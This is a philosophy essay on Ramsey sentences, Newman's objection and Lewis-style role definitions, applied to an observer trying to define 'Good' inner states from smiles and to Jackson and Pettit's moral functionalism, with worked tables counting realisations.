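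All 48 realisations predict the same smiles. If she wants each patient to be in a Good state, she has a definite aim, because in every realisation p2 is in a Good state and p1 is not. But the aim is definite only because the theory ties being in a Good state to smiling, so in practice she wants her patients to smile. The definition doesn't specify anything behind the smiles for her to care about.

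Suppose instead that she cares about the states themselves and wants there to be more Good ones. Her definition doesn't settle what this aim is, because it doesn't fix how many states are Good now or which ones they are. The number ranges from one to three across the 48 realisations, and each of the four states is Good in 24 of them. If she could preserve only one state, her definition would give her no reason to choose any of them over the others.

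Watching more patients would help only in part. If four patients each had a different one of the four states, the number of Good states would equal the number of patients who smile, which would be enough for an agent interested only in the total. But there would still be 24 realisations, one for each way to assign the states to the patients, and she would have no way to tell which states are Good.

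She also loses the ability to disagree with a colleague about which states are Good. Suppose she adds to her theory that no state without a host is Good, while the colleague adds that every such state is Good. Neil Dewar's *Ramsey equivalence* (2017) gives a test for whether two theories have logically equivalent Ramsey sentences. They do if and only if every model of either theory matches some model of the other in how many things there are and how the observable properties apply to them. The two theories pass this test, since their Ramsey sentences are both true if there are at least two inner states, regardless of who smiles. Dewar objects that a realist cannot accept such a weak standard for when two theories have the same content, and it seems at least as hard to accept for two people trying to decide which states to protect.

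### Does the objection ignore observation?

Zahar thinks Newman's objection succeeds only because Russell made a mistake he could easily have corrected. Russell wrote as if scientists use observations to infer a purely structural description and then discard the observation terms. If he had kept those terms, his claim would have been one that experiments can refute, as in the example of the medicine. On this view, the objection neglects the role of observation in science. John Worrall, who has defended the same position with Zahar, set out the objection in 2007 as a four-step argument. The second step is that the Ramsey sentence of any theory is true if there are enough objects.

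Ketland (2013), in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, replies that this second step is false but that the objection does not need it. Ketland instead compares believing the Ramsey sentence with Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, on which to accept a theory is to believe only that it is empirically adequate. Ketland takes this to mean that the theory has an empirically correct model. Structural realists wanted a position between constructive empiricism and full realism, but by Ketland's theorem, believing the Ramsey sentence adds to believing that the theory is empirically adequate only a belief about the number of unobservable things.

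Zahar had also questioned whether one can separate what a Ramsey sentence adds from its observational content. If the observational content consists of reports about individuals, such as that this patient took the medicine and smiled, then the Ramsey sentence adds something to it. Even a list of reports covering every observable thing does not logically imply that everyone who took the medicine smiled, because there could be something else that took it and did not smile. If general claims also count as observational content, then the Ramsey sentence in this example is itself such a claim, and Demopoulos and Friedman would be saying only that it follows from itself.

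This dilemma doesn't seem to threaten the theorem. Ketland objects that some defenders of structural realism have redefined empiricism more strictly than van Fraassen does. Van Fraassen's empirical adequacy concerns all observable things, checked or unchecked, so it already includes the general claim about them. Since Zahar's list covers every observable thing, an actual exception would have to be an unobservable thing that took the medicine. If we count the general claim as observational, the Ramsey sentence does follow from itself, but then "is well" contributes nothing to it, which was the complaint.

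Zahar was in any case willing to accept much of the result. He worked through Putnam's proof and agreed that, given some assumptions about the number of things, the Ramsey sentence of an ideal theory is true. If two ideal theories describe different structures, the world has both. He compared this to a mathematician finding both an algebraic and a topological structure in the same set. To choose between the two theories, he would add the metaphysical principle that the more unified theory reflects the real structure of the world.

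This position may be acceptable in physics, but it doesn't help the observer and her colleague. Both could learn that the world has the structure they describe and still not know whether to protect the states without hosts. Unity doesn't clearly favour either view, since "no state without a host is Good" and "every state without a host is Good" are about equally simple.

Zahar also claims that no experimental, theoretical or aesthetic reason could favour a theory over its Ramsey sentence. Raatikainen (2012), in *Ramsification and inductive inference*, gives a separate argument against this kind of view: replacing theoretical terms with variables may destroy inductive connections between theory and observation. A theory and its Ramsey sentence are guaranteed to share only the observational consequences that follow by deduction. An observer may infer from a smile that a patient is *probably*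 in a Good state, and from this that he will probably sleep well. If Raatikainen is right, an agent whose predictive model relies on such inferences could lose predictions, as well as meaning, when she replaces "Good" with a variable.

### Keeping "hosts"

Other philosophers accept the theorem but ask why the Ramsey sentence should give up the mixed predicates. In *Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization* (2005), Cruse denies that a defender of Ramsey sentences must accept the premises that lead to anti-realism. According to Ketland (2009), Cruse argues that mixed predicates should count as observational and keep their meaning. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi made a similar proposal in 2006 for predicates such as "has mass", which apply to both observable and unobservable things. They saw nothing in the spirit of structural realism that requires giving these up.

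Here the observer already understands the word "hosts", so H is no longer a variable. Suppose that p1 hosts a and p2 hosts b. Then b is Good and a is not. Only c and d remain undecided, which leaves four possibilities for the set of Good states: {b}, {b, c}, {b, d} and {b, c, d}.

Ketland adapted his theorem to this case. The Ramsey sentence is now true if and only if the theory has a full model isomorphic to the world in its observable objects, its unobservable objects, and the observational and mixed relations among them. He thinks the reply "achieves little", because information about purely theoretical relations among unobservable things still reduces to how many of those things there are.

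He is right about purely theoretical relations, but the reply helps the observer more than this suggests. Suppose we now let patients share a state, and a third patient is also in state b but does not smile. If H is a variable, we can assign the third patient some other state and the Ramsey sentence remains true. If "hosts" keeps its meaning, no set G makes the sentence true, because b would have to be both in G and outside it. The Ramsey sentence now implies that patients in the same state either all smile or none do. This is a substantial claim about hidden states, and she could be wrong about it.

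This requires her to understand "hosts" independently of her theory. A brain scan that showed which patient is in which state would be enough, but a model fitted only to smiles would not. Demopoulos and Friedman had a similar worry about the relation Russell fell back on in his letter to Newman. They thought his appeal to it could not be convincing without a much better account of what direct knowledge of such a relation is.

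It is also hard to say which predicates are observational, as Ketland shows with "part of". A thumb is part of a hand, some blood cells are parts of the thumb, and some molecules are parts of the blood cells. If "part of" is a single observation term, the truth of some "observational" claims depends on molecules that nobody can observe. If observation terms apply only to observable things, we have to split one familiar relation into three, as the 2004 theorem requires. Ketland admits that this split is artificial, but he blames the empiricists for wanting a sharp line between observation and theory.

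The observer can settle the status of c and d by adding an axiom that only hosted states are Good:

∀s (G(s) → ∃x H(x, s))

With four states, the two constraints have these effects:

| What the theory holds fixed | Realisations | Number of Good states | Which states are Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles only | 48 | 1 to 3 | Any of the four could be |
| Smiles, and only hosted states are Good | 12 | 1 | Any of the four could be |
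| Smiles and "hosts" | 4 | 1 to 3 | b, and perhaps c or d |
| Smiles and "hosts", and only hosted states are Good | 1 | 1 | b |

The axiom alone settles how many states are Good but not which ones. Together with "hosts" it settles both, so "Good" now has a referent under Lewis's rule. But the axiom doesn't change what she should expect to see, so no smile could count as evidence for or against it. Her colleague could add the opposite axiom and also get a single realisation, {b, c, d}.

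The enlarged theory also implies an explicit definition of "Good":

G(s) ↔ ∃x (H(x, s) ∧ Smiles(x))

A Good state is one that a smiling patient is in. Dewar shows why such a definition exists, using a theorem of the logician Evert Beth. If any two models of a first-order theory that agree on the old terms must also agree on a new one, the theory implies an explicit definition of the new term. Someone who relies on Ramsey sentences therefore faces a dilemma. Either the old vocabulary always determines the new, and the new words abbreviate things we could already say, or it doesn't, and the Ramsey sentence loses distinctions that the theory made. Dewar thinks real theories are of the second kind, since two different particle collisions can set off the same detectors. Keeping the mixed predicates enlarges the old vocabulary but does not remove the dilemma.

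An abbreviation may be less objectionable in ethics than in physics. If the observer cares about whatever states smiling people are in, the definition matches what she meant. But one reason to define "Good" by its role was to learn about states unlike any she could list. She has instead obtained a single realisation by ruling that no state without a host is Good.

Lewis's rule is easier to satisfy than the condition in Beth's theorem, because it requires a single realisation only in the actual world. If a and b were the only states, keeping "hosts" would leave just one realisation, and no further axiom would be needed. Whether "Good" had a referent would then depend on there being no other states, which the observer might be unable to check. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* lists the range of the quantifiers over properties among the points that a critic of the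 argument could still question. In his 2009 paper, Ketland saw no way out except to restrict these quantifiers to natural relations.

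## Limiting which properties may fill the role

Newman's argument and Ketland's theorem both treat any set of things as a property and any set of pairs as a relation. Several philosophers have proposed restricting which sets count, and Carnap did so in the same year Newman published his objection.

### Founded relations

In *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), usually called the *Aufbau*, Carnap tried to define every concept of science from one relation between a person's momentary experiences. Roughly, the relation holds between two experiences if she remembers the earlier one and recognises that the later one is partly similar to it. All the other words in the definitions belong to logic. In section 153, Carnap asked whether he could remove this last non-logical word. He proposed taking a sufficiently complicated truth about the relation and defining the relation as the one that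 makes it true.

Carnap saw that many relations would make the statement true, since rearranging the experiences can give a different relation with the same structure. So in section 154 he excluded relations that are arbitrary lists of pairs and kept only the "founded" ones. *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* (Bueno and Meier 2019) quotes his explanation that founded relations correspond to "experienceable, 'natural' relations". Section 155 then defines the basic relation as the only founded relation that makes the statement true.

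But Carnap couldn't define "founded", and if it is not a logical word, he has only replaced one non-logical word with another. He suggested that it was "perhaps permissible" to count foundedness as a basic concept of logic because it is so general. The standard objection is that generality doesn't make a concept logical. Bueno and Meier point out that the concept of an object is just as general, yet some systems of logic cannot express it. They add that logical notions hold universally, so a logical notion of foundedness could not rule anything out.

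A common test of whether a notion is logical is whether it stays the same however we rearrange the objects. "Has exactly two members" passes, because a set of two still has two members after any rearrangement. If foundedness also passes, and one of the 24 linear orders on four events is founded, then the other 23 are founded too, because each is a rearrangement of the first. A logical notion of foundedness would therefore admit all the copies that Carnap wanted to exclude.

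Bueno and Meier keep founded relations but treat them as empirical. One of their examples is the theory of collisions, which in mathematical form describes a finite set of objects, two instants, a velocity for each object at each instant and a positive mass for each object. Any finite set fits this description, since we can assign the numbers as we like. The theory becomes informative when a physicist specifies that the objects are particles and the numbers are their actual velocities and masses, which people can experience directly or through instruments. Bueno and Meier accept that this specification gives up pure structuralism, and they think structuralism makes little sense without it.

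They leave open how widely to understand "experienceable". A strict empiricist would include only what people can observe with the naked eye, which leaves the observer of the two patients with only smiles. A realist would include whatever instruments can detect, so "hosts" would count as founded if a scanner shows which patient is in which state. It is less clear that detectability limits what "Good" can mean. If we wired a lamp to a scanner so that it lit up whenever a patient was in state a or state d, the lamp would detect the set {a, d}. To exclude that set, we need the other half of Carnap's explanation, the word "natural".

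Happiness may satisfy the first half better than most theoretical concepts, since people experience their own. David Chalmers, whose proposal Bueno and Meier compare with their own, allows a structural description of the world to include a few basic relations, such as similarity between experiences. If an observer could define the Good states as those that feel like a particular state of her own, she would have a constraint that rearranging the states doesn't automatically preserve. But she would have to know how her patients' states feel, and her model, which is fitted to smiles, doesn't include that information.

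### Choosing a realisation arbitrarily

Carnap's later definition of theoretical terms, which relies on an arbitrary choice among realisations, uses Hilbert's ε-operator. The operator's axiom is

∃x F(x) → F(εx F(x))

If anything is F, then the thing that "εx F(x)" names is F. Gogianu, in *Carnap Sentences and the Newman Problem*, repeats a simple example. Let a be the ε-representative of the class whose members are 1, 2 and 3. Then a is 1 or 2 or 3, but we can't say whether "a = 1" is true. Carnap's definition of the terms of a theory T has the same form:

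t = εX T(o, X)

The observer's theory has 48 realisations if there are four inner states, and "Good" names the set of Good states in one of them.

Gogianu concludes that the operator removes much of Newman's problem, because it selects things that satisfy the theory, but does not solve the problem of individuation. She compares the remaining problem to describing a neighbour's appearance without knowing that the neighbour has a twin. She is right about individuation, but her claim that the operator removes much of Newman's problem seems too generous, because the operator selects from the same 48 realisations as before. These include arbitrary copies, and the operator may select one.

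She also discusses Michael Friedman's defence of Carnap. Carnap was neutral about whether theoretical entities are real, and let his variables range over numbers and classes of numbers. He did not think that a theory has any factual content beyond what it implies about observable events, so Newman's objection did not threaten his view. This position is consistent in physics, but the observer can't adopt it if she wants to protect certain states. Under Carnap's definition, "Good" names some states, but the observer can't discover which ones, and has no reason to prefer them to the states that the operator might have picked instead.

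### Putnam's reply to added conditions

In *Humility and Constraints on O-Language*, Leuenberger (2010) distinguishes two threats in Putnam's model-theoretic arguments. One is triviality, where every consistent theory seems to come out true. The other is indeterminacy, where even a true theory does not settle what its words refer to. Both arise because Putnam copies a model's relations onto things in the world.

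The obvious reply is to add a condition on reference. The observer could say, for example, that "Good" names a set of states only if a state in that set caused p2's smile. Putnam answered that any such condition is "just more theory", because it is a sentence whose words need interpreting like any others. In the model used earlier to prove Ketland's theorem, the number 2 stands for p2's state, and a random matching pairs this number with state a. If the model also includes a relation called "caused" between the number 2 and the smile, the matching copies it to a relation between a and the smile. The enlarged theory is then true, with "caused" naming the copied relation.

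If the theorist insists that she meant causation and not a copy of it, Putnam would add that statement to the theory and interpret it in the same way. He could do this with any condition she states, so no condition will help if conditions can restrict reference only by being part of the theory.

### Lewis on natural properties

Lewis rejected this last assumption in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), where he distinguished between stating a constraint and satisfying it. If words refer to what caused people to use them, an interpretation has to match the actual causes, whatever anybody says about causation. A child can use "cow" to refer to cows without having a theory of reference. Putnam's copied relation makes the sentence about causation true, but it is not causation, so an interpretation that relies on it violates the constraint.

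Lewis defended causal theories of reference against Putnam in this way, but he preferred naturalness as the constraint. Things that share a natural property are really similar, and the property helps explain what they can do. A few fundamental properties, perhaps including mass and charge, are perfectly natural. Other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined in terms of these. On this view, the correct interpretation of a theory is the one that best combines making the theory true with assigning fairly natural properties to its words. The world therefore helps fix what our words mean, and the theory need not mention naturalness.

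Suppose that b and d share a pattern of brain activity, that a and c share a different one, and that no other set of states has anything in common. Only {a, c} and {b, d} can then be values of G. As before, p1 is in fact in state a and p2 in state b. With no restriction on H, the numbers of realisations are as follows:

| Sets that may count as Good | "Hosts" is a variable | "Hosts" keeps its meaning |
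|---|---|---|
| Any set | 48 | 4 |
| {a, c} or {b, d} | 8 | 1 |
| {b, d} only | 4 | 1 |

If "hosts" keeps its meaning, the single realisation makes b and d the Good states. This improves on the observer's earlier result, when she stipulated that no state without a host is Good. No patient has been in state d, and her theory does not mention it, but it counts as Good because it resembles b. The definition therefore applies to a state she could not have listed.

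The restriction also leaves some structures unrealised, as Newman demanded. Suppose a third patient is in state d and does not smile. If any set may count as Good, she can choose {b} and keep her theory, but if only {a, c} and {b, d} may count, her theory is false.

Psillos objects that a structural realist can't use this restriction, because knowing which sets are natural means knowing something beyond structure. Dewar disputes this in *Ramsey equivalence*. A group in algebra seems purely structural, yet it consists in certain sets of sequences of its members being privileged. But Dewar's example doesn't show how to tell which sets in the world are privileged. The observer need not settle this dispute, because she isn't committed to structuralism. She only needs there to be a fact about which states resemble each other.

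What she values may not be natural. What people call happiness includes relief, excitement and contentment, and these may have no more in common physically than the two minerals called jade. Suppose she would care about b and c if she knew everything about the four states. Lewis's constraint still assigns {b, d} to her word, so her aim would be definite but wrong. The interpretation depends on how well a property fits her predictive model and on how natural it is, and neither depends on what she cares about. She could add her judgements about particular states to the theory, but those judgements would then constrain the interpretation, and she would need some of them before she had the definition.

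### Natural properties that swap roles

When "hosts" is a variable and both {a, c} and {b, d} are natural, eight realisations remain. The Good states are b and d in four of them, and a and c in the other four. The two patterns of brain activity can swap roles as long as the states assigned to the patients change to match. So restricting G to natural properties does not let her tell Good states from the rest. She could do so if {b, d} were the only natural set, but then Good states would have to share something that the other states do not share with one another.

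Lewis's "Ramseyan Humility" (2009) describes a related possibility, a world just like ours except that mass is found wherever charge is found here, and vice versa, with the laws changed to match. All our observations would be the same, and so would the true theory once we replace its theoretical terms with variables. Lewis concluded that we can't know which fundamental property plays which role. In a second version of the argument, a property that doesn't exist in our world replaces mass throughout. The replacement has to belong to the same category, so a quantity with only a size can't replace one that also has a direction.

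Leuenberger reads the paper as conceding that naturalness blocks triviality but not indeterminacy. But Lewis assumes that the final theory has exactly one *actual* realisation, and the others are merely possible. So the word "mass" can refer to a definite property even though we do not know which one. The observer is worse off because all eight of her realisations consist of states that actually exist.

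Leuenberger reconstructs the argument from three premises:

1. Whatever we can know follows from some truth that we can state without the new theoretical terms.
2. Whatever we can state without those terms depends only on how the fundamental properties are arranged, and not on which properties they are.
3. Different fundamental properties could have had the same arrangement.

He considers the second premise the weakest. Lewis never states or defends it, and places few limits on the old vocabulary. That vocabulary may include metaphysical terms and words like "I" and "here", and it need not be extensional. For example, if the old vocabulary includes a word for how a state feels, and how a state feels depends on which property is involved, then we can describe a difference between two worlds with the same arrangement.

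For a valued concept, it matters whether the agent values the role or the property that fills it. An engineer who wants a lighter bridge has no reason to mind if some other property plays the role of mass. Happiness may be different. Russell thought that the beauty of a picture might depend on the actual qualities of what we see, and someone could hold that happiness matters because of what it is like and not because of what it does. If another property took over its role, everyone would smile and report being happy as before, but there might be nothing worth caring about. Lewis's argument shows that naturalness would not help us detect such a change. It doesn't show that the change has happened, or even that it could happen to happiness, which is presumably not a fundamental property.

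### "It is a law that"

In *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, Melia and Saatsi (2006) considered several ways to restrict the quantifiers, including limiting them to natural, intrinsic or qualitative properties. A qualitative property concerns what things are like, so "identical to a or d" is not one. They thought the restriction to qualitative properties was too weak. If no two states are exactly alike, one sufficiently long description fits only a and another fits only d. "Fits the first description or the second" is then a qualitative property that only a and d have, and we could find one for any other set in the same way.

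The restriction does help when things are exactly alike. Suppose that "hosts" keeps its meaning and that c and d are exactly alike. Then no qualitative property can apply to one without the other, so only two of the four possible sets of Good states remain, {b} and {b, c, d}. But Melia and Saatsi thought worlds with so much symmetry are extremely rare.

They also objected to restricting the quantifiers to natural properties. Scientists sometimes discover that a property they had considered fundamental is a disjunction of several others. Structural realists want a Ramsey sentence to remain true after such discoveries, since it is supposed to capture what successive theories have in common. The restriction creates the same problem for the observer. If a neuroscientist found that the Good states have two unrelated physical bases, no natural property would fill the role and the observer's wish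 would not refer to anything, although she might see no reason to care about her patients any differently.

The triviality proof also assumes that the theory is in an extensional language, as Saatsi points out in his thesis *Re-thinking Scientific Realism* (2005), which draws on joint work with Melia. Such a language can state which things have which properties, but not that one property depends on another or that a correlation is a law. Lewis's 1970 paper did not assume an extensional language, since it allowed "it is a law that" and "because" among the old words.

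Melia and Saatsi accordingly suggested adding an operator that means "it is physically necessary that". Writing it as □, we get a stronger Ramsey sentence:

∃H ∃G □ [the observer's theory]

This requires one relation H and one property G that fit the theory in every physically possible situation. For example, if her patients had smiled only by coincidence when in certain states, those states might fit the theory in the actual situation but not in others.

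A 2016 version of *Ramsey equivalence* shows that this accomplishes little if the quantifiers remain unrestricted. The variables now range over functions that assign a set of things to each possible situation. Suppose that every physically possible situation matches some model of the theory in its observable facts and in how many things it contains. In each situation, we can copy the model's hidden relations onto the real things as before. We then combine the copies into a single function, which might assign {a, d} to the actual situation, {b} to one in which p1 smiles instead, and so on. These sets may have nothing in common except that we chose them, but the function still counts as a value of G, and the new Ramsey sentence is true.

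With the operator, the sentence also implies that the theory's observable consequences hold in every physically possible situation, not just in this one. But the operator adds nothing about hidden states except how many things there are in each situation. To exclude the patchwork function, we would have to deny that it is a genuine property, so we still need to restrict the quantifiers.

Using "causes" as an old word that relates states to smiles works better. Suppose the observer defines a Good state as one that would cause anyone in it to smile. If b and d would do this and a and c would not, then b and d are Good, whether or not anybody has ever been in d. Putnam could reinterpret "cause" along with everything else, but on Lewis's view the interpretation must respect actual causation.

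However, she has again defined "Good" explicitly in words she already understood, and the definition may not match what she values. Tetanus can fix a patient's face in a grin, and if that grin counts as a smile, her definition counts the state that causes it as Good. She could add more causes and effects to the definition, for example that Good states make people want to stay in them and that kindness tends to produce them. Each addition excludes some unwanted states, but she has to know in advance which causes and effects matter. A predictive model fitted to smiles gives her no reason to distinguish the cause of a grin from the cause of a happy smile unless the distinction helps it predict smiles.

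### When two theories have the same structure

Dewar raises a different problem for restricted quantifiers. If a Ramsey sentence expresses the structural content of a theory, two theories should have the same structure exactly when their Ramsey sentences are logically equivalent. *Ramsey equivalence* tests several restrictions against this standard and finds each too strict or too lax.

Suppose first that the quantifiers range over some privileged sets, with no conditions on which sets these are. Let the only privileged set of states be {b, d}, and let "hosts" keep its meaning. The observer says that patients smile if and only if they are in a Good state. Her colleague says that they smile if and only if they are *not* in a Bad state, where "Bad" means "not Good". The observer's Ramsey sentence is true, because {b, d} can fill the role of "Good". Her colleague's is false, because {a, c} is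 not privileged, nor is any other set that contains a but not b, even though the two seem to be stating the same theory. Dewar gives a more abstract example of the same kind. The problem arises readily on Lewis's view, since the absence of a perfectly natural property is not usually perfectly natural itself.

Some people aim to promote happiness and others to prevent suffering. Even if the two concepts were exact opposites, a role definition restricted in this way could pick out a property for one but not the other, leaving one group with nothing to promote or prevent.

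We can repair this by also admitting every set we can define from the privileged sets in logical terms. The set {a, c} then qualifies because it contains just the states that are not in {b, d}. But Newman's problem returns if the definitions may name individual states, because every set then qualifies. For example, "is a or is d" defines {a, d}. The problem also returns without names if no two states are exactly alike, because a long enough description can then pick out each state.

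Even if we limit the definitions enough to prevent this, Dewar finds the resulting standard too lax. Compare two theories:

- Every state is Good or not Good.
- Every Good state is conscious.

The first is a truth of logic, while the second is a substantial claim, and one that many people would consider important in deciding what to value. If "Good" and "conscious" are both theoretical terms, the Ramsey sentence of the second theory is

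∃X ∃Y ∀s (X(s) → Y(s))

We can make this true by choosing the same set for X and Y, so it is also a truth of logic, and the two Ramsey sentences are equivalent. The observer could avoid this by keeping "conscious" as an old word, but she would face the same difficulty with any claim that relates two of her new words only to each other.

The 2016 version of *Ramsey equivalence* also combines this kind of restriction with the operator □. A single definition has to pick out the right set in every possible situation, which rules out many patchwork functions even when no two things are exactly alike. Two theories have equivalent sentences of this kind exactly when each can interpret the other, meaning we can define each theory's theoretical words in the other's vocabulary so that its axioms come out true. Dewar considered this the best version so far, but it still doesn't distinguish the two theories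 above. To interpret the second theory in the first, we define both "Good" and "conscious" as the first theory's "Good". In the other direction, we can leave "Good" as it is.

Dewar doubts that further adjustments will help. If we admit more sets, the standard becomes even laxer, and if we admit fewer, it again separates theories that differ only in wording. He suggests that structural realists stop trying to write a sentence that contains only a theory's structure, and instead say when two theories have the same structure, perhaps when we can translate each into the other and the translations undo each other. "Every Good state is conscious" fails this test when we compare it with the truth of logic, because translating both "Good" and "conscious" as "Good" loses the difference between them.

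His criticism is less damaging to Lewis's definitions than to structural realism. The observer doesn't need a Ramsey sentence to express the full content of her theory, as long as "Good" refers to the right states. Dewar's alternative wouldn't identify those states for her either. Her theory and her colleague's translate perfectly into each other, with "Good" for "not Bad" and "Bad" for "not Good". The translation works equally well whether the Good states are b and d or b and c.

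## Moral words defined by their role in folk morality

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit use Lewis's method to define moral words. On their view, moral functionalism, words like "right" and "good" get their meanings from their roles in folk morality, the theory implicit in ordinary people's moral opinions. *Moral Functionalism* (Jackson and Pettit 2023) models the view on similar definitions of words for mental states. Most clauses of folk morality classify acts and outcomes, and only some predict what people will do, so it is only partly a predictive model. But it contains many more words with settled meanings than a model fitted to smiles does, so the meanings of its moral terms should be easier to determine.

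### Three kinds of clause

Input clauses go from facts described without moral words to moral conclusions. Internal role clauses connect moral notions with each other. Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour.

| Clause | Example | Words already understood |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Inflicting suffering is bad | "inflicting suffering" |
| Internal role | What is best is always permissible | only logical words, such as "always" |
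| Output | People who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians | "believe", "eating meat", "tend", "vegetarian" |

Jackson and Pettit expect people to dispute the details. For instance, some philosophers think an agent must always do what is best, while others find this too demanding. But both sides probably accept the weaker clause in the table.

To get a definition, we write folk morality as one long sentence T(M1, …, Mn), where the Ms are the moral words, and replace each of them with a variable. If "right" is the i-th word, then

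y is right ↔ ∃x1 … ∃xn [ y has xi ∧ T(x1, …, xn) ]

An act is right if it has the property that fills the "right" place in folk morality. When this definition is written out in full, the defining side contains no moral words. Almost everyone accepts that two acts alike in every non-moral respect must also be alike morally, and Jackson and Pettit use this feature of the definition to explain why.

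Jackson and Pettit's main evidence is the way philosophers argue. Critics of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, commonly make three complaints. They say it implies that punishing someone known to be innocent is not wrong in itself, that it never permits doing less than the best, however great the sacrifice, and that nobody could live up to it. The first complaint concerns an input clause, the second an internal role clause, and the third an output clause. Jackson and Pettit think utilitarians would win the argument if they could answer all such complaints, which is what one would expect if the clauses give moral words their meaning.

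Unlike Lewis's definition, this formula does not require that only one sequence of properties satisfy T, though Jackson and Pettit presumably assume this, since they speak of "the property" that fills the place. The formula gives odd results if several sequences satisfy T.

Suppose the only acts are keeping a promise, giving to charity, lying for profit and killing for fun. A tiny folk morality has one internal role clause, that each act is either right or wrong and none is both. It also has two input clauses, that keeping the promise is right and that the killing is wrong. If any set of acts counts as a property, four sets can fill the "right" place, because charity and lying can each be included or left out. The formula makes an act right if *some* realisation counts it as right, so charity and lying are both right. By the matching formula for "wrong", both are also wrong, which contradicts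 the internal role clause. Lewis's rule avoids the contradiction but leaves "right" without a referent.

### The permutation problem

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that definitions of this kind may fail for a reason unrelated to arbitrary sets. He began with colours, and a pair of definitions that Lewis (1997) gives as examples in *Naming the Colours* shows the difficulty. Red is the surface property that typically causes experience of red, and experience of red is the inner state that red things typically cause. Each definition uses the word that the other is supposed to explain. If we remove the circle by replacing both terms with variables, we are left with a surface property that typically causes some inner state in people who look at it, and green fits that description equally well.

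Adding relations among the colours helps less than one might expect. Suppose folk theory arranges six colours in a ring by resemblance:

```
red — orange — yellow — green — blue — purple — (back to red)
```

Orange is between red and yellow. If we swap "red" with "yellow" and "green" with "purple", that statement and every other statement about which colours are neighbours remain true. The ring of six colours has twelve such symmetries, because we can turn it to any of six positions, with or without reversing it.

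This problem differs from Newman's, and with six colours we can count how much each contributes. There are 6! = 720 ways to match six colour words with six surface properties. If "resembles" is also a variable, all 720 satisfy the theory, because for each matching, some relation arranges the properties in the required ring. There are 60 such relations, and each allows twelve matchings. Newman's objection is that the theory doesn't determine which of the 60 relations is meant. We can answer it by letting "resembles" keep its ordinary meaning, which leaves only the ring that the properties really form. Smith's objection concerns the twelve matchings that still fit that ring. We know how the properties are arranged in it, but not which word refers to which property.

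One remedy is to include examples. If we add that ripe tomatoes are red, only two matchings are left, the correct one and one that swaps orange with purple and yellow with blue. If we also add that bananas are yellow, only the correct one is left. Another remedy is to include asymmetries among the colours. Orange and purple look like mixtures of their neighbours, but the other four colours do not. Adding this fact reduces the twelve matchings to two without any examples.

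Smith suspected that moral words have the same problem, because we explain so many of them in terms of each other. The internal role clause about the four acts shows how this could happen, since it still holds if we swap "right" and "wrong". A richer theory might add that nothing is both good and bad, that acts with only good results are right, and that acts with only bad results are wrong. That theory still holds if we swap "good" and "bad" as well.

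Suppose that the two kind acts, keeping the promise and giving to charity, really have something in common, that the lie and the killing do too, and that no other set of the four acts is natural. The numbers of realisations are then:

| Sets that count as properties | Internal role clause only | With the two input clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Any set of acts | 16 | 4 |
| The two natural sets | 2 | 1 |

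The 2 in the bottom row is due to the permutation problem. Restricting the properties excludes all the arbitrary sets but leaves open whether "right" applies to the kind acts or to the cruel ones. The input clauses settle this, because "keeping a promise" and "killing" keep their meanings. But when any set counts as a property, the input clauses still leave four candidates, so we need both constraints.

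Morality may also contain asymmetries that do not depend on examples. If someone is required to do two things together, she is plausibly required to do each. But it can be wrong to do two things together, such as drinking and driving, without being wrong to do either. So "required" and "wrong" can't swap places, even in a theory without input clauses. This answers Smith's question about which position belongs to which word, at least for these two words, but not Newman's objection, which arises even for structures without symmetries.

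Output clauses, such as "people tend to do what they believe to be right", also break the symmetry. If "right" and "wrong" swapped properties, this clause would imply that people tend to do what they believe to be cruel. The clause also excludes many arbitrary sets, because people must be able to have beliefs about the property, and those beliefs must motivate them. Jackson and Pettit derive similar requirements from the usefulness of moral language. They think this usefulness would be hard to explain unless moral terms picked out properties that we can reason about, that we tend to promote, and that make communal life go better when we do.

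The output clauses constrain "right" through the words "believe" and "tend", so the constraint comes from psychology. An analytic functionalist about the mind also defines "believe" by its role in folk psychology. If she replaced the words of both theories with variables at once, the output clauses would constrain "right" only as well as folk psychology constrains "believe". The output clauses also fail to rule out "legal" and "customary", because people tend to do what they believe to be legal or customary, and obeying laws and customs often makes communal life go better. We again need input clauses, such as ones about cruel laws, to separate "right" from these.

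### Williamson's dilemma

Williamson's *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences* (2001) criticises an earlier version of the view, in Jackson's *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), for assuming that exactly one sequence of properties satisfies folk morality. If folk morality is weak enough to guarantee that some sequence satisfies it, it may be so weak that several do.

Jackson and Pettit give an example of the opposite danger. Someone might insist on a strong output clause, on which believing that an act is right *entails* wanting it done. She could then argue that no property has this feature, so nothing is right. J. L. Mackie reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s by arguing that nothing meets the demanding conditions he set for moral properties. Weakening "entails" to "often leads to" avoids this result but allows more properties to satisfy the clause.

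Input clauses involve the same trade-off. In the example with four acts, we could get a single realisation by adding that giving to charity is right and that lying for profit is wrong. But then we would have stated the moral status of every act, and "right" would only abbreviate a list. Jackson and Pettit's input clauses are looser. They write that killing is "typically" wrong and that telling the truth is very often what one ought to do. Such clauses are more likely to be true, but they leave open the exceptions, which are mostly what people argue about.

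The principle that acts alike in every non-moral respect are alike morally does little to narrow the candidates for "right". It excludes only a candidate that treats two exactly similar acts differently. The promise, the gift, the lie and the killing differ in many non-moral ways, so all four candidates comply with the principle. The same would be true for almost any collection of real acts.

### Close enough

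Jackson and Pettit think some properties fill the roles in folk morality "near enough", and they don't require a perfect fit. They compare this with the discovery that atoms can be split. Physicists could have concluded that there were no atoms, but they sensibly relaxed the clause that said atoms can't be split. Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, use the term "best deserver" for the idea that "right" refers to whatever comes closest to playing its role, if that comes close enough. They add that folk morality may well be mistaken in places. For example, it might assign two roles to one property when a different property plays each.

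This makes it easier for "right" to refer to something, but it introduces ties. Suppose people hold both that it is always right to do what makes people happiest on the whole and that it is never right to punish the innocent. Sometimes punishing an innocent person would make people happiest, so no property satisfies both clauses. "Makes people happiest" satisfies the first, and "makes people happiest among the options that do not punish the innocent" satisfies the second. To say which property fits the role better, we have to decide which clause matters more, and a utilitarian and her critic will decide differently. The Ramsey sentence doesn't include this ranking, so it has to come from the moral judgements of whoever applies the definition.

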